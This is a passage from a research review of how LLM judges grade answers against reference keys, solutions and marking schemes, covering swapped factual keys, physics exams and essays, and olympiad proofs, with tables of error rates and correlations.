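Judges seem to override ordinary keys much less often than the keys in the swap experiment. For *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a person checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash against the keys and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the key answered who played the girl in the 2003 film. The response correctly stated that the boy and girl characters are unnamed. The judge ignored the key and marked the response correct, which is hard to call a mistake.

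### Prompts that did not solve the problem

Lee and colleagues tried four prompt changes with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows the accuracy gap in points on two of the question sets, where a smaller gap is better.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Instruction to use only the key | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
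| Worked examples with swapped keys | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning, majority of several runs | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

Explicitly telling the judge to ignore outside knowledge cut the gap by 30% to 40% on all four question sets when the swaps were random, but made little difference when they were plausible. Like the *VerifyBench* prompt, the judge prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) contains such an instruction: "Do not rely on external knowledge." That line probably helps somewhat, but these results give no reason to assume a judge like GPT-4o will fully follow it.

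The worked examples showed GPT-4o how to pass a response that matched a false key. They barely changed the gap with random swaps and widened it slightly on every question set with plausible swaps.

Reasoning before grading had mixed effects. With random swaps it hurt on three of the four sets, probably because it let GPT-4o recall the true answer and act on it. With plausible swaps, the kind of false key a benchmark might really contain, it helped on all four sets and nearly removed the problem on PopQA and FreshQA, where the gap fell to about two points. Lee and colleagues are still right that no prompt removed the problem everywhere.

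### Whether more capable judges do better

Lee and colleagues also conclude that the problem does not shrink as judges become more capable. Their evidence is about model size, and it holds up among ordinary models. With random swaps on NQ-Open, Qwen 3 had a gap of 23.7 points at 4 billion parameters and 28.9 at 30 billion. A bigger model has learned more facts, so a false key can contradict more of what it has learned.

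The reasoning judges do not fit this conclusion. The reasoning version of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 lost 13.8 points on SciQ, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. Size also helped the reasoning models, since the 4-billion-parameter version lost 40.0. GPT-5, the most capable judge in the test, lost 2.3. It seems fairer to say that extra size alone does not help an ordinary model, while strong reasoning models mostly follow a false key of the right type.

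Why they do so is less clear. Telling GPT-4o to reason raised its gap on SciQ to 66.2 points, so writing out steps cannot be the whole explanation. Training for reasoning may also make a model better at following the grading instructions, but GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

Newer judges can still differ in how strictly they apply a key. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 900 answers to factual questions. A human annotator had found 499 of these answers free of factual errors. When the prompt asked about faithfulness to the key, GPT-5.4 rejected 381 of the 499 and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 84. When it asked about factual correctness instead, they rejected 76 and 54. Both were frontier models, so the difference under the first prompt came more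 from how they interpreted the instruction than from their ability. Valjakka and colleagues recommend that a benchmark state which standard it uses.

### When a judge should overrule the key

These accuracies all measure agreement with the key. If we measure agreement with the truth instead, every verdict under a swapped key changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so GPT-5's 95.3% becomes 4.7% and Qwen 2.5 72B's 35.1% becomes 64.9%. GPT-4o stays at about 50% because it failed true and false responses alike. It graded these responses poorly by either standard, so grading by the truth does not explain its departures from the key.

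For a judge that cares about the truth, Bayes' rule again gives the answer. Let q be the chance that the judge's own answer is right and k the chance that the key is. If the two make mistakes independently and the question has a single answer, then when they disagree the odds in favour of the judge are

q(1 − k) / [k(1 − q)].

These odds are above 1 exactly when q is greater than k. If keys are right 95% of the time, the judge in the earlier example, which was 60% sure, should defer to the key, but a judge that is 99% sure should overrule it, with odds of about 5 to 1 in the judge's favor. This calculation assumes the judge knows how accurate it is. A judge that is often 99% sure of false things will overrule correct keys.

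When facts change after the judge's training, the judge should defer to a newer key. *LiveSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search financial sources, recomputes the keys to its live questions. Between 14 and 16 September 2026, the keys to 56 of 85 questions changed. No model could have learned those answers in training, so a judge that relied on its training would grade against old data.

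Old benchmarks have the reverse problem, because their keys can go out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked up current answers to the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks and found that between 24% and 64% of the keys no longer matched. One key from 2023 still gives China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it. GPT-4o-mini gave an up-to-date answer that contradicted the key on 17% to 24% of these questions, depending on the benchmark. The exact rates are uncertain because the automatic lookup was right in only about 90% of the cases that people checked.

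A judge may be unable to tell from the prompt whether a key is current or outdated. If the judge believes the answer is "India" and the key is "China", the key could be three years old, or it could reflect a change missing from the judge's training data. A date beside the key would often show which, but none of the prompts that Lee and colleagues tested included one.

Some keys were wrong from the start. For *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed all 2,500 items of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions from many fields. Only 668 passed unchanged. The reviewers repaired another 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Many of the faults were in the wording of the question, so most keys were not necessarily false. But on the items where the question or the key was wrong, the average accuracy of eight leading models rose by 30 to 40 percentage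 points after the repairs. On material like this, k is well below 95%, and automatic deference to the key causes more grading errors.

Overruling the key is safer when the evidence is in the prompt than when the judge relies on memory. *Locomo-Plus* (2026), which tests how well AI agents remember long conversations, describes a key with an inconsistent weekday. Two human graders followed the key and failed a response that placed the event on Saturday. The LLM judge checked the dialogue, passed the response and pointed out the error in the key. This is a single example, but anyone can check the judge's reason against the dialogue, which is not possible when a judge recalls a fact from memory.

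A judge can also report its disagreement without acting on it. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) revised a document-reading benchmark, starting with questions where one system's confident answer was wrong according to the key. Reviewers checked these questions against the source pages, which led to most of the corrections. In about 95 other cases, a capable system disagreed with the key, but the reviewers could not prove the key wrong and left it unchanged. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) similarly used model disagreement to find bad labels in fact-checking data, and its human annotators attributed 68 of the flagged cases to model errors. If the judge had overruled the key in those cases, it would have replaced correct labels with wrong ones.

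## Physics exams and essays marked with correct, false and no solutions

A short factual answer is right or wrong, but most exam questions allow partial credit. A judge can take two marks off a questionable response instead of failing it, and a faulty key can lower everyone's marks without changing who scores highest. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of marking at Durham University.

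Their judges were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. They also averaged the judges' marks for each response and treated the average as another judge, called the committee.

| Material | Amount | Source of the human mark | What the judges saw besides the task and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| University exam answers | 771 | The person who set the question | Nothing |
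| School and textbook answers | 1,151 | Majority of three markers | Nothing, a correct solution or a false one |
| Short essays | 275, in 55 scripts of five | Average of five markers | Nothing, guidance, or guidance and marked examples |
| Plots from a laboratory course | 1,400 | Three markers | A 0–5 scale and the notebook leading up to the plot |

In the first two rows, GPT-3.5 wrote all the school and textbook answers, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the exam answers. Because no students wrote these answers, Yeadon and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on how well the judges would do with real students, who make different mistakes and use methods taught on the course. They found no sign that judges favour AI-written work in general. The essays included some written by people, and the judges were harsher on the AI-written ones, while the human markers gave both groups almost the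 same average.

### Structured questions

DeepSeek-V3.2 created the false solutions by making one mechanical change to each correct solution, such as flipping a sign, doubling the main number or shifting it by a factor of ten. The table gives each judge's average error on the school and textbook questions, as a fraction of the marks available, and its Spearman rank correlation with the human marks.

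| Judge | Error: no solution | Error: correct | Error: false | Rank: no solution | Rank: correct | Rank: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
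| Committee | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

All three human markers agreed on 77% of these questions, and a single marker differed from the majority by 0.051 on average. That average slightly understates the disagreement, because each marker's own vote helped decide the majority. The markers also worked from the reference answer, so a judge given the correct solution has the same advantage as in the tests by Krumdick and colleagues.

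A correct solution helped the judges almost entirely by exposing mistakes in responses that deserved to lose marks. On the 652 responses that the humans gave full marks, the committee's error was 0.079 without a solution and 0.084 with one. The overall averages imply that the solution cut its error on the other 499 from about 0.19 to 0.08.

The cases in which all five judges disagreed with the humans show the same pattern. Without a solution, all five gave full marks to 13 responses that the humans had given zero. One of these responses calculated the force on the bottom of a swimming pool as 4,198,320 N, which leaves out air pressure. With the correct solution, only 2 such cases remained. One had a final value within about 2% of the key, so the judges may have treated the difference as rounding.

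The judges unanimously gave zero to 12 responses that deserved full marks when they had a solution, up from 9 without one. One such response gave a length difference of 9.361 yards, where the textbook has 9.4. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that a solution gives judges a stricter template. The counts are small, though, and the instructions also changed, since only the prompt with a solution included the instruction to "be strict about what earns credit".

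The comparison between correct and false solutions is cleaner because both used the same prompt. The false solution raised the committee's error from 0.083, with the correct solution, to 0.316. On the 652 full-mark responses, individual judges had errors between 0.29 and 0.60 with the false solution, and roughly 0.04 to 0.12 with the correct solution or none. The judges could usually tell that these responses were right when they marked without a solution, but many still took marks away because the responses didn't match the false solution.

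Combining five judges into a committee barely reduced the error, which was 0.316 compared with an average of 0.320 for the individual judges. When the judges had no solution, disagreement between them was a good warning sign, and sending the 20% of responses they disagreed on most to a human would have caught 59% of the committee's total error. But judges given the same false solution can all make the same mistake. In five cases, all on questions worth several marks, every judge gave zero to a response that deserved full marks.

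Judges did not need an answer key for every task. Rank correlations were 0.61 to 0.69 on the university exams, where no judge had a solution, and 0.84 to 0.91 on the plots for the three models that could read images. Gemini's average error on the plots was 4.2 marks out of 70, while pairs of human markers differed by 2.4 to 5.2 marks. A judge can check visible features of a plot directly, such as whether the axes and labels are sensible.

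### How the error can rise while the order holds

Suppose a judge uses a false solution to grade five responses, each worth up to six marks. The judge withholds the marks for the final answer but still gives some credit for working.

| Response | Human | Judge with correct solution | Judge with false solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 1 |
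| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average error | | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Rank correlation with human | | 1 | 1 |

The false solution makes the average error six times as large but still leaves the responses in the correct order. The larger error would not change who wins a prize, but with a pass mark of three, response C would now fail.

Most of the school questions in the study carried only one or two marks, which left little room for partial credit. On a one-mark question, a judge that follows a false solution gives zero to both right and wrong responses, so its marks no longer rank the right ones higher. The correlations stayed fairly high partly because judges did not always follow the false solution.

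The correlations may also have stayed high because each question had only one response, so they compare responses to different questions. If they use raw marks, a decent response to a four-mark question will usually outrank any response to a one-mark question, whichever key the judge is given. Yeadon and colleagues are right that the false key affected the ranking less than the marks, but a committee correlation of 0.77 is weak evidence that judges with a false key could rank a class of students answering the same question. The correlation also fell considerably for some individual judges, from 0.82 to 0.59 for DeepSeek.

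### Marked examples and the essays

The essays were about 300 words each, on topics such as the Kuhn–Popper debate in the philosophy of science. Human markers graded them out of 100 in steps of five. The LLM judges marked them in three conditions: blind, with the guidance the human markers had used, and with that guidance plus five marked examples.

| Marking condition | Average mark | Standard deviation | Committee's average error | Committee's rank correlation |
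|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 | – | – |
| No guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Guidance and marked examples | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.03 |

The marked examples cut the average error by three quarters but had no measurable effect on the ranking. Yeadon and colleagues chose examples from the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of the human averages, and the marks shown in the prompt were 12.2, 13.0, 13.4, 13.6 and 14.2 out of 20, or only 61 to 71 out of 100. The examples therefore showed a judge that had been giving marks in the fifties that nearly everything belonged in the sixties, but their marks were too close together to help it separate better work from worse.

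A judge that gave every essay 66 without reading any of them would miss the marks of the five examples by 2.8 on average, less than the committee's error of 3.2. A low average error on these essays is therefore no evidence that a judge can tell a good essay from a poor one.

It is less clear whether this is anchoring in the sense of a distortion. The examples give real information about the scale, and a new human marker would want to see them too. The narrower spread is also sensible if the aim is to predict the average of five markers, because averages vary less than single marks. It becomes a problem when a university uses such marks to measure how each student did.

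The human markers hardly agreed with one another either. Two markers differed by 6.8 marks on average, and the rank correlation between them averaged 0.054. Only about 3.5% of the variation in their marks reflected stable differences between scripts. The average of the five markers is therefore a poor guide to quality. By the standard formula for combining markers, even a perfect judge would be expected to correlate with it at only about 0.4. A correlation from 55 scripts has a margin of error of roughly ±0.26, so the experiment could detect a very good judge but might easily miss a moderately good one.

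Yeadon and colleagues do not conclude that language models are bad at marking essays. When DeepSeek marked the essays several times, its rankings correlated with one another at 0.82 to 0.85, so it applied a fairly consistent standard, though not one that matched the human average.

Changing only the instructions can also lower a grader's average error without improving its ranking of students. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, had six model configurations mark a discrete mathematics exam, first with a strict prompt and then with one that was more generous with partial credit. The generous prompt lowered the error for all six. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error in the total mark fell from 12.7 to 8.0, but the correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. With only 28 scripts, the drop in correlation could be chance.

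### Model answers, rubrics and graded examples in other courses

Graded examples improved LLM judges' ordering of short technical answers. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders*, Zhao, Silva and Poulsen (2025) gave judges five answers to the same question with their human marks, but no model answer. They chose the examples at random or for their similarity to the answer being graded. On questions from a data structures course, GPT-4o's correlation with the human marks was 0.64 with no examples, 0.80 with random ones and 0.88 with similar ones. Its root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight, fell from 20.6 points out of 100 to 14.9 and then 11.7. The pattern was the same on two other datasets.

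The Durham examples had nearly identical marks, so a judge could learn the scale from them but very little about what earns credit. Short answers to technical questions differ more clearly in quality, and human graders agree on them more easily. An example chosen for similarity may also be almost identical to the answer being graded, in which case the judge can copy its mark. This resembles reference-guided grading, except that the reference can be a wrong answer with a low mark.

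A model answer can help one judge and harm another on the same exam. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi et al., 2026) tested judges on two computer science exams. Unlike the Durham structured answers, these were real students' work, mostly long answers in code, and two people had marked each one. On the first exam, Gemini Flash-Lite under-marked by an average of 1.8 points out of 35 with the reference solution and over-marked by an average of 3.3 points without it. Its average error was 3.3 points with the solution and 4.1 without.

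Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's error instead fell by 3.1 points without the solution. When it had the solution, its written reasons show that it often penalised harmless differences, such as other variable names. On the second exam, removing the solution barely changed its error, so the problem was not a fixed trait of the model. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) describes a similar problem with proofs, where a judge sometimes gave lower grades to students whose approach differed from the instructor's.

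A model answer shows what deserves full marks but gives little guidance on how much an incomplete answer is worth. *Using Large Language Models for Automated Grading of Student Writing about Science* (2024) reports that GPT-4's grades differed significantly from an instructor's when it had only an example answer, and this may be why. Adding a rubric removed the significant difference, although that does not show that each student got the right grade. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in a bioinformatics course, a rubric alone made judges too strict, graded examples alone made them too generous, and using both worked best.

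### Deferring to a false solution and overruling a false fact

The Durham judges often deferred to a false solution, whereas many judges in the swapped-key experiment overruled a false fact. Much of this difference comes from how the experiments paired keys with responses, which also explained much of the conflict with the results of Krumdick and colleagues. A Durham response would seldom repeat the error in the false solution. When Lee and colleagues paired plausible false keys with correct responses on SciQ, eleven of their thirteen judges marked the correct response wrong more than half the time. GPT-4o did so in 94% of cases and GPT-5 in 96%.

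Judges overruled the false key most often when the response repeated it, so the Durham judges might also have refused marks to a response with the same flipped sign as the solution. The data best support this difference in pairing as the explanation. Four other explanations have been less well tested.

**Strength of prior belief** has partial support. Lee and colleagues found that judges overruled the supplied answer more often on facts they probably knew well. But the Durham judges deferred to false solutions even on responses they could recognise as right, so knowledge alone does not make a judge resist. A judge may recognise a right answer without being sure of it, however, and the Durham data do not measure the judges' confidence. Comparing the five judges does not help much, because Gemini had the lowest error both without a solution and with a false one, while Grok had the second lowest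 without a solution and the highest with a false one.

Letting a judge reason through the problem might strengthen its own belief about the answer. When Yeadon and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step, its error under false solutions fell from 0.369 to 0.253. But DeepSeek-Reasoner, which reasons before every answer, had an error of 0.391 with the ordinary prompt. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that it may use its longer reasoning to compare the response with the solution instead of checking the physics.

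**Plausibility of the false key** explains much of why judges accepted a key over the facts, but not why they deferred to false solutions in the Durham study. On SciQ, all thirteen judges were more willing to pass a response that repeated a plausible false key than one that repeated a random one. When the response was true, which is the pairing that resembles Durham, seven judges sided with a plausible key more often than with a random one, and six did so less often. The Durham study has no implausible keys for comparison, because all its false solutions kept the format of the correct ones.

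Neither experiment tested whether a worked solution carries more authority with a judge than a bare name. The difference between the two can also be small, because the solution to a one-mark physics question can be as short as "2.59 kg". A direct test would give a judge the same false final answer with and without the faulty working that leads to it.

**The wording of the instructions** affects marks, but nobody has shown that it accounts for this difference. When Lee and colleagues tried GPT-4o with another published grading template, the model's accuracy gap for plausible false keys on SciQ rose from 22 to 44 points. Habibullah and colleagues told judges, in a short added preamble, to award the minimum defensible score and to refuse partial credit for code that did not run. On the first exam, 14 of 17 open-weight models then had average errors of at least 8 points out of 35, and three gave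 almost every student zero.

The Durham prompt told judges to compare each response strictly with the solution, but also to credit an alternative method that was clearly correct. It didn't tell them what to do if the solution itself looked wrong. Rerunning the false solutions with a prompt that allows judges to challenge them would show how much of the deference came from the original prompt.

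## Competition proofs that are almost right

Proofs are harder to grade than physics answers because the grader has to judge the argument itself. A well-written proof can fail because of a single false step, so proofs are a good test of whether judges accept near misses. They also test whether judges reject correct work, because most competition problems have several valid proofs, and a correct one may look nothing like the official solution.

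An answer key that gives only the final answer is not enough to grade a proof. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), thirteen people with experience of the International Mathematical Olympiad or its national selection rounds graded 5,062 proofs by language models as correct or incorrect. On a set of problems with final answers, OpenAI's o3 scored almost 30% lower when it needed a valid proof as well as the right answer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 8% lower.

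### A solution and a marking scheme for the same problem

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested what else a judge should see. Their benchmark, ProofBench, has 145 problems from six competitions. The models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem, and experts marked the resulting 435 proofs from 0 to 7. When more than one expert marked a proof, their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

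Six judges then marked the proofs with no extra material, with a reference solution, with a marking scheme, or with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the schemes from the reference solutions. The experts used the same schemes as a guide rather than a checklist.

Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) shows what a grading scheme adds. A polynomial P of degree n has real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some fixed k smaller than n, every degree-k factor of P with real coefficients has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root. The reference solution assumes that all the roots are real and reaches a contradiction in four steps.

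| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Show that it is enough to consider n = k + 1 | 1 |
| Divide P by each of its n linear factors in turn. Each of the n results has a zero among its n − 2 inner coefficients, so two of them have a zero in the same position | 2 |
| Show that the largest factor common to those two results, Q, has two zero coefficients in a row | 2 |
| Prove a lemma: a polynomial with two zero coefficients in a row cannot have only distinct real roots | 2 |

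The scheme also caps the total at 5 if the proof of the lemma is flawed, and at 3 if the argument stops after the second step.

Suppose a proof gets the first three steps right, then claims that by Descartes' rule of signs, a polynomial has no more real roots than sign changes between successive coefficients. It argues that each missing term removes one possible sign change, so Q, with two terms missing, must have at least two nonreal roots. The argument is wrong because the rule limits only the number of positive roots. The same reasoning would allow x² − 1 at most one real root, but it has two, 1 and −1. The mistake is easy to miss because the lemma is true and Descartes' rule can prove it.

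Under the scheme this proof gets 5 points. The first three steps earn 5, and if the judge adds a point for a partial proof of the lemma, the cap keeps the total at 5. A judge with no material might overlook the mistake and award 7, or notice it and award 2. The reference solution would help the judge find the mistake, because it includes a count of sign changes in both Q(x) and Q(−x), but it doesn't show how many points to deduct. The scheme does, but a judge with only the scheme has to find the mistake unaided.

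### Why the scheme helped more than the solution

The table gives each judge's average error in points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Judge | Nothing | Solution | Scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 ± 0.15 | 1.33 ± 0.12 | 1.07 ± 0.14 | 0.96 ± 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 ± 0.14 | 1.40 ± 0.12 | 1.02 ± 0.14 | 1.06 ± 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 ± 0.16 | 1.91 ± 0.15 | 1.14 ± 0.14 | 1.34 ± 0.15 |
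| o4-mini | 1.91 ± 0.21 | 1.50 ± 0.16 | 1.23 ± 0.18 | 1.37 ± 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 ± 0.25 | 2.74 ± 0.22 | 1.30 ± 0.18 | 1.36 ± 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 ± 0.26 | 2.37 ± 0.18 | 1.83 ± 0.19 | 2.20 ± 0.20 |

With no extra material, o3's marks were 0.92 points too high on average. Giving it a solution reduced this to 0.48, and with both documents its average mark was almost exactly right.

Giving DeepSeek-R1 a reference solution barely helped. It over-marked proofs by 2.58 points without one and 2.45 with one. The experts' average mark was only about 2.4, so giving every proof zero would have produced a smaller error. A marking scheme cut R1's error by more than half.

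Five of the six judges had a lower average error with the scheme alone than with both documents. The intervals for these two conditions overlap for all six judges, though only just for GPT-4o, so the differences could be due to chance. The scheme's advantage over the solution is clearer, since the intervals for that comparison overlap only for o4-mini.

The wording of the prompts also differed. The prompt with the scheme alone required the judge to follow it exactly, while the prompt with both the scheme and a solution called the scheme advisory and told the judge to credit other valid methods. When Ma and colleagues gave three judges both documents with a strict prompt, the errors were 1.10 for o3, 1.23 for Gemini and 1.27 for o4-mini, close to their errors with the scheme alone. So the wording probably explains much of the apparent harm from adding a solution, and also o3's apparent gain.

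Strict wording mainly made the judges less generous. It cut Gemini's over-marking from 0.63 to 0.32 points, but all three judges became slightly worse at ranking proofs of the same problem.

The scheme helped partly because it was the one the experts had used. When Ma and colleagues kept the solution but replaced the scheme, o3's error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 with a scheme written by Gemini and to 1.20 with one written by o3 itself. With the solution and no scheme, the error was 1.33, so the new schemes gave less than half the benefit of the original. Two reasonable schemes can assign different values to the same lemma, and a judge cannot guess which values the experts used.

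The final system, ProofGrader, has o3 mark each proof five times with both documents and takes the median. Its average error is 0.93. Ma and colleagues also used it to choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Its choices averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for the best possible choices and 2.48 for a judge that only ruled proofs correct or incorrect. Such a judge cannot rank proofs that receive the same verdict.

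### Too many points for weak proofs

Without any material, o3 over-marked proofs worth 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. On proofs worth 5 to 7, it marked 0.8 points lower than it did with both documents. Uncertainty could explain some of this pattern, because a judge that is unsure and stays near the middle of the scale will overrate bad proofs and underrate good ones.

But some of the mistakes were too large for that. On problem B5 of the 2022 Putnam competition for undergraduates, o3 without material called a proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7. With both documents, it found that a crucial inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs whose grades differed most between the two conditions, and 80% of them were polished but had fundamental logical errors.

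The over-marking also seems related to whether the judge can solve the problem, as in the experiment by Krumdick and colleagues. On problems where o3's own proof had scored 2 or less, o3 over-marked by 1.4 points when it had no material. On problems where its proof had scored 5 or more, it gave 0.9 points less without material than with both documents. But problems that o3 cannot solve mostly have weak proofs, so the 1.4 points may largely reflect the same over-marking as the 1.7 points for weak proofs. A better test would compare equally weak proofs of problems that o3 can and cannot solve.

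Judges seem to be better at recognising a complete proof than at scoring an incomplete one. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when given no reference material, almost never gave fewer than 3 points. It separated complete proofs from the rest quite well, but could not reliably tell partial progress from none.

This may be why seeing a solution helped so little when judges only had to rule proofs correct or incorrect. When Dekoninck and colleagues gave eight judges the true solution, accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The test used 292 proofs, too few to rule out a modest benefit. Many of the problems were public, so the judges may already have seen the official solutions in training.

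### Choosing the closest of several solutions

A reference solution is less useful when the proof takes a different route. RefGrader therefore starts from a collection of solutions that Mahdavi and colleagues gathered from an online forum. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each proof in five stages:

1. It groups similar solutions together.
2. It finds the group closest to the proof.
3. It divides a solution from that group into main steps.
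4. It distributes seven points among those steps.
5. It looks for errors in the proof and awards the points.

Mahdavi and colleagues tested this on proofs from the 2025 IMO and USAMO and on 90 proofs of problems from the IMO Shortlist, the pool the IMO chooses its problems from. The table shows the average error in points.

| Material for the judge | IMO and USAMO 2025 | IMO Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
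| Nothing | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Closest solution | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Closest solution and a scheme based on it | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| The same, with points for intermediate results proved | 1.26 | 1.20 |

Without a solution or a marking scheme, the judge did worse than if it had given every proof the average mark, which would have produced errors of about 1.87 and 1.68. The closest solution alone helped little on the 2025 problems, and most of the improvement came with the scheme. The human graders had not used RefGrader's schemes, so the improvement cannot come from the judge and the graders working from the same document. Extra computation does not explain it either, since averaging repeated marks from the simple judge brought no consistent gain.

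RefGrader treats a contradiction between the proof and the reference solution as an error in the proof. This could be wrong if the reference contains a mistake, or if the two are about different objects, for example because they use the same letter for different quantities.

### Flawed proofs copied from the key

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) created 48 almost-correct proofs by planting errors in correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems. The errors were meant to lower the score by a chosen number of points. Logical gaps were the most common error, followed by misapplied theorems.

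Two experts marked each proof. Their agreement was 0.76, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. No judge reached 0.70 even with both the solution and the marking scheme, and the best reached only 0.53 without them. The judges included newer models than ProofBench's, such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The two documents slightly raised the judges' average agreement with the experts, but they also made 13 of 14 judges more generous. In ProofBench, the same documents had made judges less generous. The table shows how far the average marks from GPT-5 and GPT-4o, which appear in both benchmarks, were above or below the experts'.

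| Judge | ProofBench: nothing | ProofBench: both | Planted errors: nothing | Planted errors: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.30 | −0.60 | +0.96 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.82 | +0.80 | +3.06 |

The most likely explanation is how the proofs were made. A proof with a planted error is an edited copy of the reference solution, so a judge that compares the two finds that they nearly match. The models in ProofBench wrote their own proofs, so a flawed one did not necessarily resemble the reference solution. Seeing the reference solution may therefore help a judge find errors in a proof that takes a different approach, but make errors harder to notice in a proof that follows it closely.

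Ma and colleagues found that ProofGrader also made this kind of mistake, sometimes giving too many marks to proofs that closely followed the marking scheme's structure but had a false central claim.

The two benchmarks also used different prompts and graders, and Ospanov and colleagues chose to penalize errors in fundamental steps heavily. A study could isolate the effect of resemblance by having a judge mark each flawed proof twice, once beside the solution it came from and once beside a valid solution that uses another method.

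Some of the smaller judges agreed better with the experts when they had neither the reference solution nor the grading scheme. Qwen3-8B's average error was 3.07 points with both documents and 2.44 without them. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that small models anchor on the scheme's surface form and so award most of the points on each line. They also found that these models often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up. Because the judges got either both documents or neither, the experiment cannot show which one made the grading worse.

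Changing the grading procedure can reduce the over-marking. Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a defence of every mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rate how fair the marks were, focusing on the most promising ones. With this method, Gemini 3 Pro's over-marking fell from 1.38 points to 0.34, and its kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.63. The method made little difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had not been over-marking.

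### Valid proofs by unfamiliar methods

The USAMO scheme awards the last two points for a complete proof of the lemma by Rolle's theorem or Descartes' rule. Newton's inequalities give another valid proof. If a polynomial has distinct, nonzero real roots, the square of each inner coefficient is greater than the product of its two neighbors. Two coefficients in a row therefore can't both be zero, because that would require 0 to be greater than 0.

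A strict judge could refuse the two points because the scheme does not mention this method. It might also apply the scheme's rule that merely stating theorems earns no credit. Under the flexible ProofBench prompt, the judge should match a valid step to the part of the scheme that serves the same purpose, which would earn both points.

Incomplete proofs that use a different method from the official solution are harder to mark fairly. The experts who reviewed ProofBench's machine-written schemes noted that partial credit usually followed the steps of the official solution. On one problem from another olympiad, the official scheme instead gave credit for the strength of the bound proved, whatever the method. A contestant who proved a good bound by an unusual argument could score well under the official scheme and poorly under the machine-written one.

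Prompts can also be unclear about how much freedom the judge has. *QED-Nano* (2026), a paper on training a small proof-writing model, compares five grader prompts. The one labelled "strict" requires the judge to follow the marking scheme, but later describes the scheme as advisory and ranks it below mathematical validity.

In the classroom study *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), an LLM judge sometimes marked students down for departing from the instructor's approach. The judge, built on o3-mini, and two teaching assistants, one graduate and one undergraduate, each used a rubric to grade 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. On the quality of the solution, the two assistants chose the same level 87% of the time, while the judge agreed with the graduate assistant 67% of the time. On the last part, which depended on earlier ones, the assistants agreed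 on 93% of answers, while the judge agreed with each of them on only 33%.

In many of these disagreements, the model had found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than the assistants did. It also required steps that the course let students skip. Mahinpei and colleagues do not say how often it penalised an unfamiliar approach. The model always had the instructor's solution, so their study cannot show whether it would have been fairer without one.

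### Machine summaries shown to human graders

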